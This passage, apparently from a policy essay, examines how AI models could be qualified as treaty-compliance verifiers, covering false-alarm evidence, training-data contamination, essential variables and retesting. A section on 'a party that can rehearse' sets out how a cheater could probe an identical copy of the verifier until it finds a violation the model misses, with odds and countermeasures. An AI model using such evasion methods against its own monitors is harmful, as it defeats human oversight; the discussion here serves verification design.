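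The competition provides much less evidence about false alarms. The organisers gave the systems 13 bug reports to judge, eight valid and five invalid. Even a perfect record on the five invalid ones would support only the claim that the false positive rate is below 45%. Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw, but the organisers used them to look for unknown real flaws, so they don't count as clean samples. The scoring was also lenient, since a system whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only 6% of its score on that challenge. A compliance test would have to penalise false accusations far more heavily.

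Reliability would also matter in a qualification test. The winning team built much of its lead after its two closest rivals' systems had stopped working partway through the final. (Several of the researchers who drew this conclusion work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.) Another system produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. If a model crashes during a qualification test, the parties should record "unsure" and count the violations it never reached as misses. The organisers also ran three unscored rounds beforehand, which exposed faults in time to fix them. Two states could hold similar practice rounds, using samples that don't count towards the result.

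The other problem was that the answer key changed. DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63, which raised the share found by the same 54 discoveries from 77% to 86%. An honest correction of that size could cause a serious dispute between rivals, which is one reason to fix the list of answers by fingerprint before the test.

### What can make a pass misleading?

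A model may do well on test material because the material was in its training data. If the parties freeze the model before anyone writes the samples, it can't have been trained on them. But if they plant violations in popular open-source code, the model may have memorized the original and may detect the violations as changes from it. It would not have this advantage on a company's secret codebase. The parties could reduce the advantage by writing new code or using private code that one side is willing to reveal.

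Planted violations may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. This was true of inserted errors in the tests on agents' records, and machined notches are likewise easier to recognise than real cracks. The parties could get more realistic test records by carrying out small training runs that break the rule than by editing the logs of compliant runs.

Even realistic samples may differ from the code the model will inspect. The nuclear rules deal with this by listing "essential variables", such as the type of probe and the scanning speed. If a procedure allows a range of values, the tests have to cover the minimum and the maximum. For an AI verifier, the list might include the size of the codebase, the programming languages and the length of the logs. Before an inspection, the sealed computer could measure the real records and report whether they fall within the tested range, because the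 pass doesn't apply to records outside it.

This check only covers differences that somebody thought to list. The blind tests for nuclear inspectors concentrated on cracks that form while a plant is running and did not address manufacturing flaws. The researchers believe inspectors have since mistaken some of these flaws for new cracks, which led to unnecessary and expensive repairs. A model could similarly pass on tidy sample code and then wrongly report a violation because of a company's harmless habit that none of the samples contained.

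Updates are easier to detect, because any change to the model or its instructions changes the fingerprint, but it is less clear how to respond to them. The nuclear industry has requalified new software versions by testing them on a smaller set of flaws or by analysing what changed. A smaller set seems too weak a test for language models, since an update can change how readily a model reports problems, as it did between the two Claude Opus versions in code review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. A qualification could likewise lapse whenever the fingerprint changes.

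The parties also need to decide beforehand what a failed retest would mean for earlier verdicts. Inspectors who look for stress corrosion cracks must requalify every three years, and only 57% of those using manual equipment passed the retest on their first attempt. Cumblidge and D'Agostino argue that this does not cast doubt on the inspectors' earlier work, because chance strongly affects each result. A model with 95% recall would fail the 29-violation test 77% of the time, so a failure after an earlier pass would not prove that the model had become worse. But an inspected party that had received an unfavourable verdict would cite the failure to dispute it.

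### A party that can rehearse

In most of the tests behind this evidence, nobody was trying to get faulty work approved. Programmers' mistakes, like the cracks that inspectors look for, are not designed to escape detection. A party that deliberately breaks an agreement, however, can choose how to do it and, as mentioned earlier, can rehearse on an identical copy of the AI verifier.

The qualification test measures average recall over many samples, but a cheater needs only one violation that the model misses. Suppose the model catches all of 299 planted violations, which supports recall of at least 99%. If its recall is exactly 99% and a party privately tries independent ideas for violations, the chance of finding one that the model misses is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The party can then use only that idea, and the model's recall on it could be close to zero. A larger test would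 raise the number of attempts needed, but each attempt requires little more than running the model.

Real attempts would not be independent, and some violations may be impossible to disguise if the records are complete. Practice helps most when the model has to judge what a piece of code is for, and least when the decisive check is done by an ordinary program, such as one that adds up the tokens in a log.

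The parties could measure part of this effect by having two teams write violations. One team would have no access to the model, while the other would have an identical copy and a fixed amount of time to practise. The difference in recall would show how much that amount of practice helps a team evade detection. A state could practise for much longer than any test team, so recall on the second team's violations would still be an optimistic estimate. Requiring the model to catch every practised violation isn't realistic, because the second team would keep working until it found one the model missed.

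Brundage and colleagues are similarly cautious about audits of AI companies in general. They want auditors to protect audit criteria against gaming, and they define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Two states could give a joint commission the same power over approved models.

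Three remedies would make rehearsal less useful, though none would eliminate it.

The parties could test the model regularly. Each retest should use new samples or ones kept secret in earlier rounds, because either side can prepare a model for a sample once it has been revealed. The nuclear industry reuses its expensive specimens, so it forbids examiners to disclose the results for individual ones. Rival states could not easily copy that practice, because each wants to check the scoring. Using unrevealed samples protects the test score from such preparation, but it doesn't stop a party from practising on the model itself.

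Another remedy is to approve several models and choose one at random after the inspected party has handed over its records. To be sure of escaping, a cheater would then need a violation that all of them miss. If each of four models missed 1% of attempts independently, only one attempt in 100 million would get past all four. However, models tend to miss the same violations. If one attempt in 1,000 got past all four, a cheater would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding one. That is ten times as many as for a single model, which makes cheating harder but not prohibitively so. Running all four models and accepting a flag from any of them would catch more violations, but it could nearly quadruple the rate of false alarms. A random choice keeps that rate at the average of the four.

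Re-audits of the stored records by newer models would be the hardest to prepare for. Fingerprints published at the first inspection would show that the records had not changed since. The rise from 37% to 86% in one year of DARPA's competition suggests how much more a later model might find, although the teams faced different flaws in the two rounds. Each new model would need its own qualification test, and every re-audit would add to the risk of falsely accusing an innocent company. The threat of a re-audit would also deter a state less if the state expected to gain a decisive advantage before it took place.
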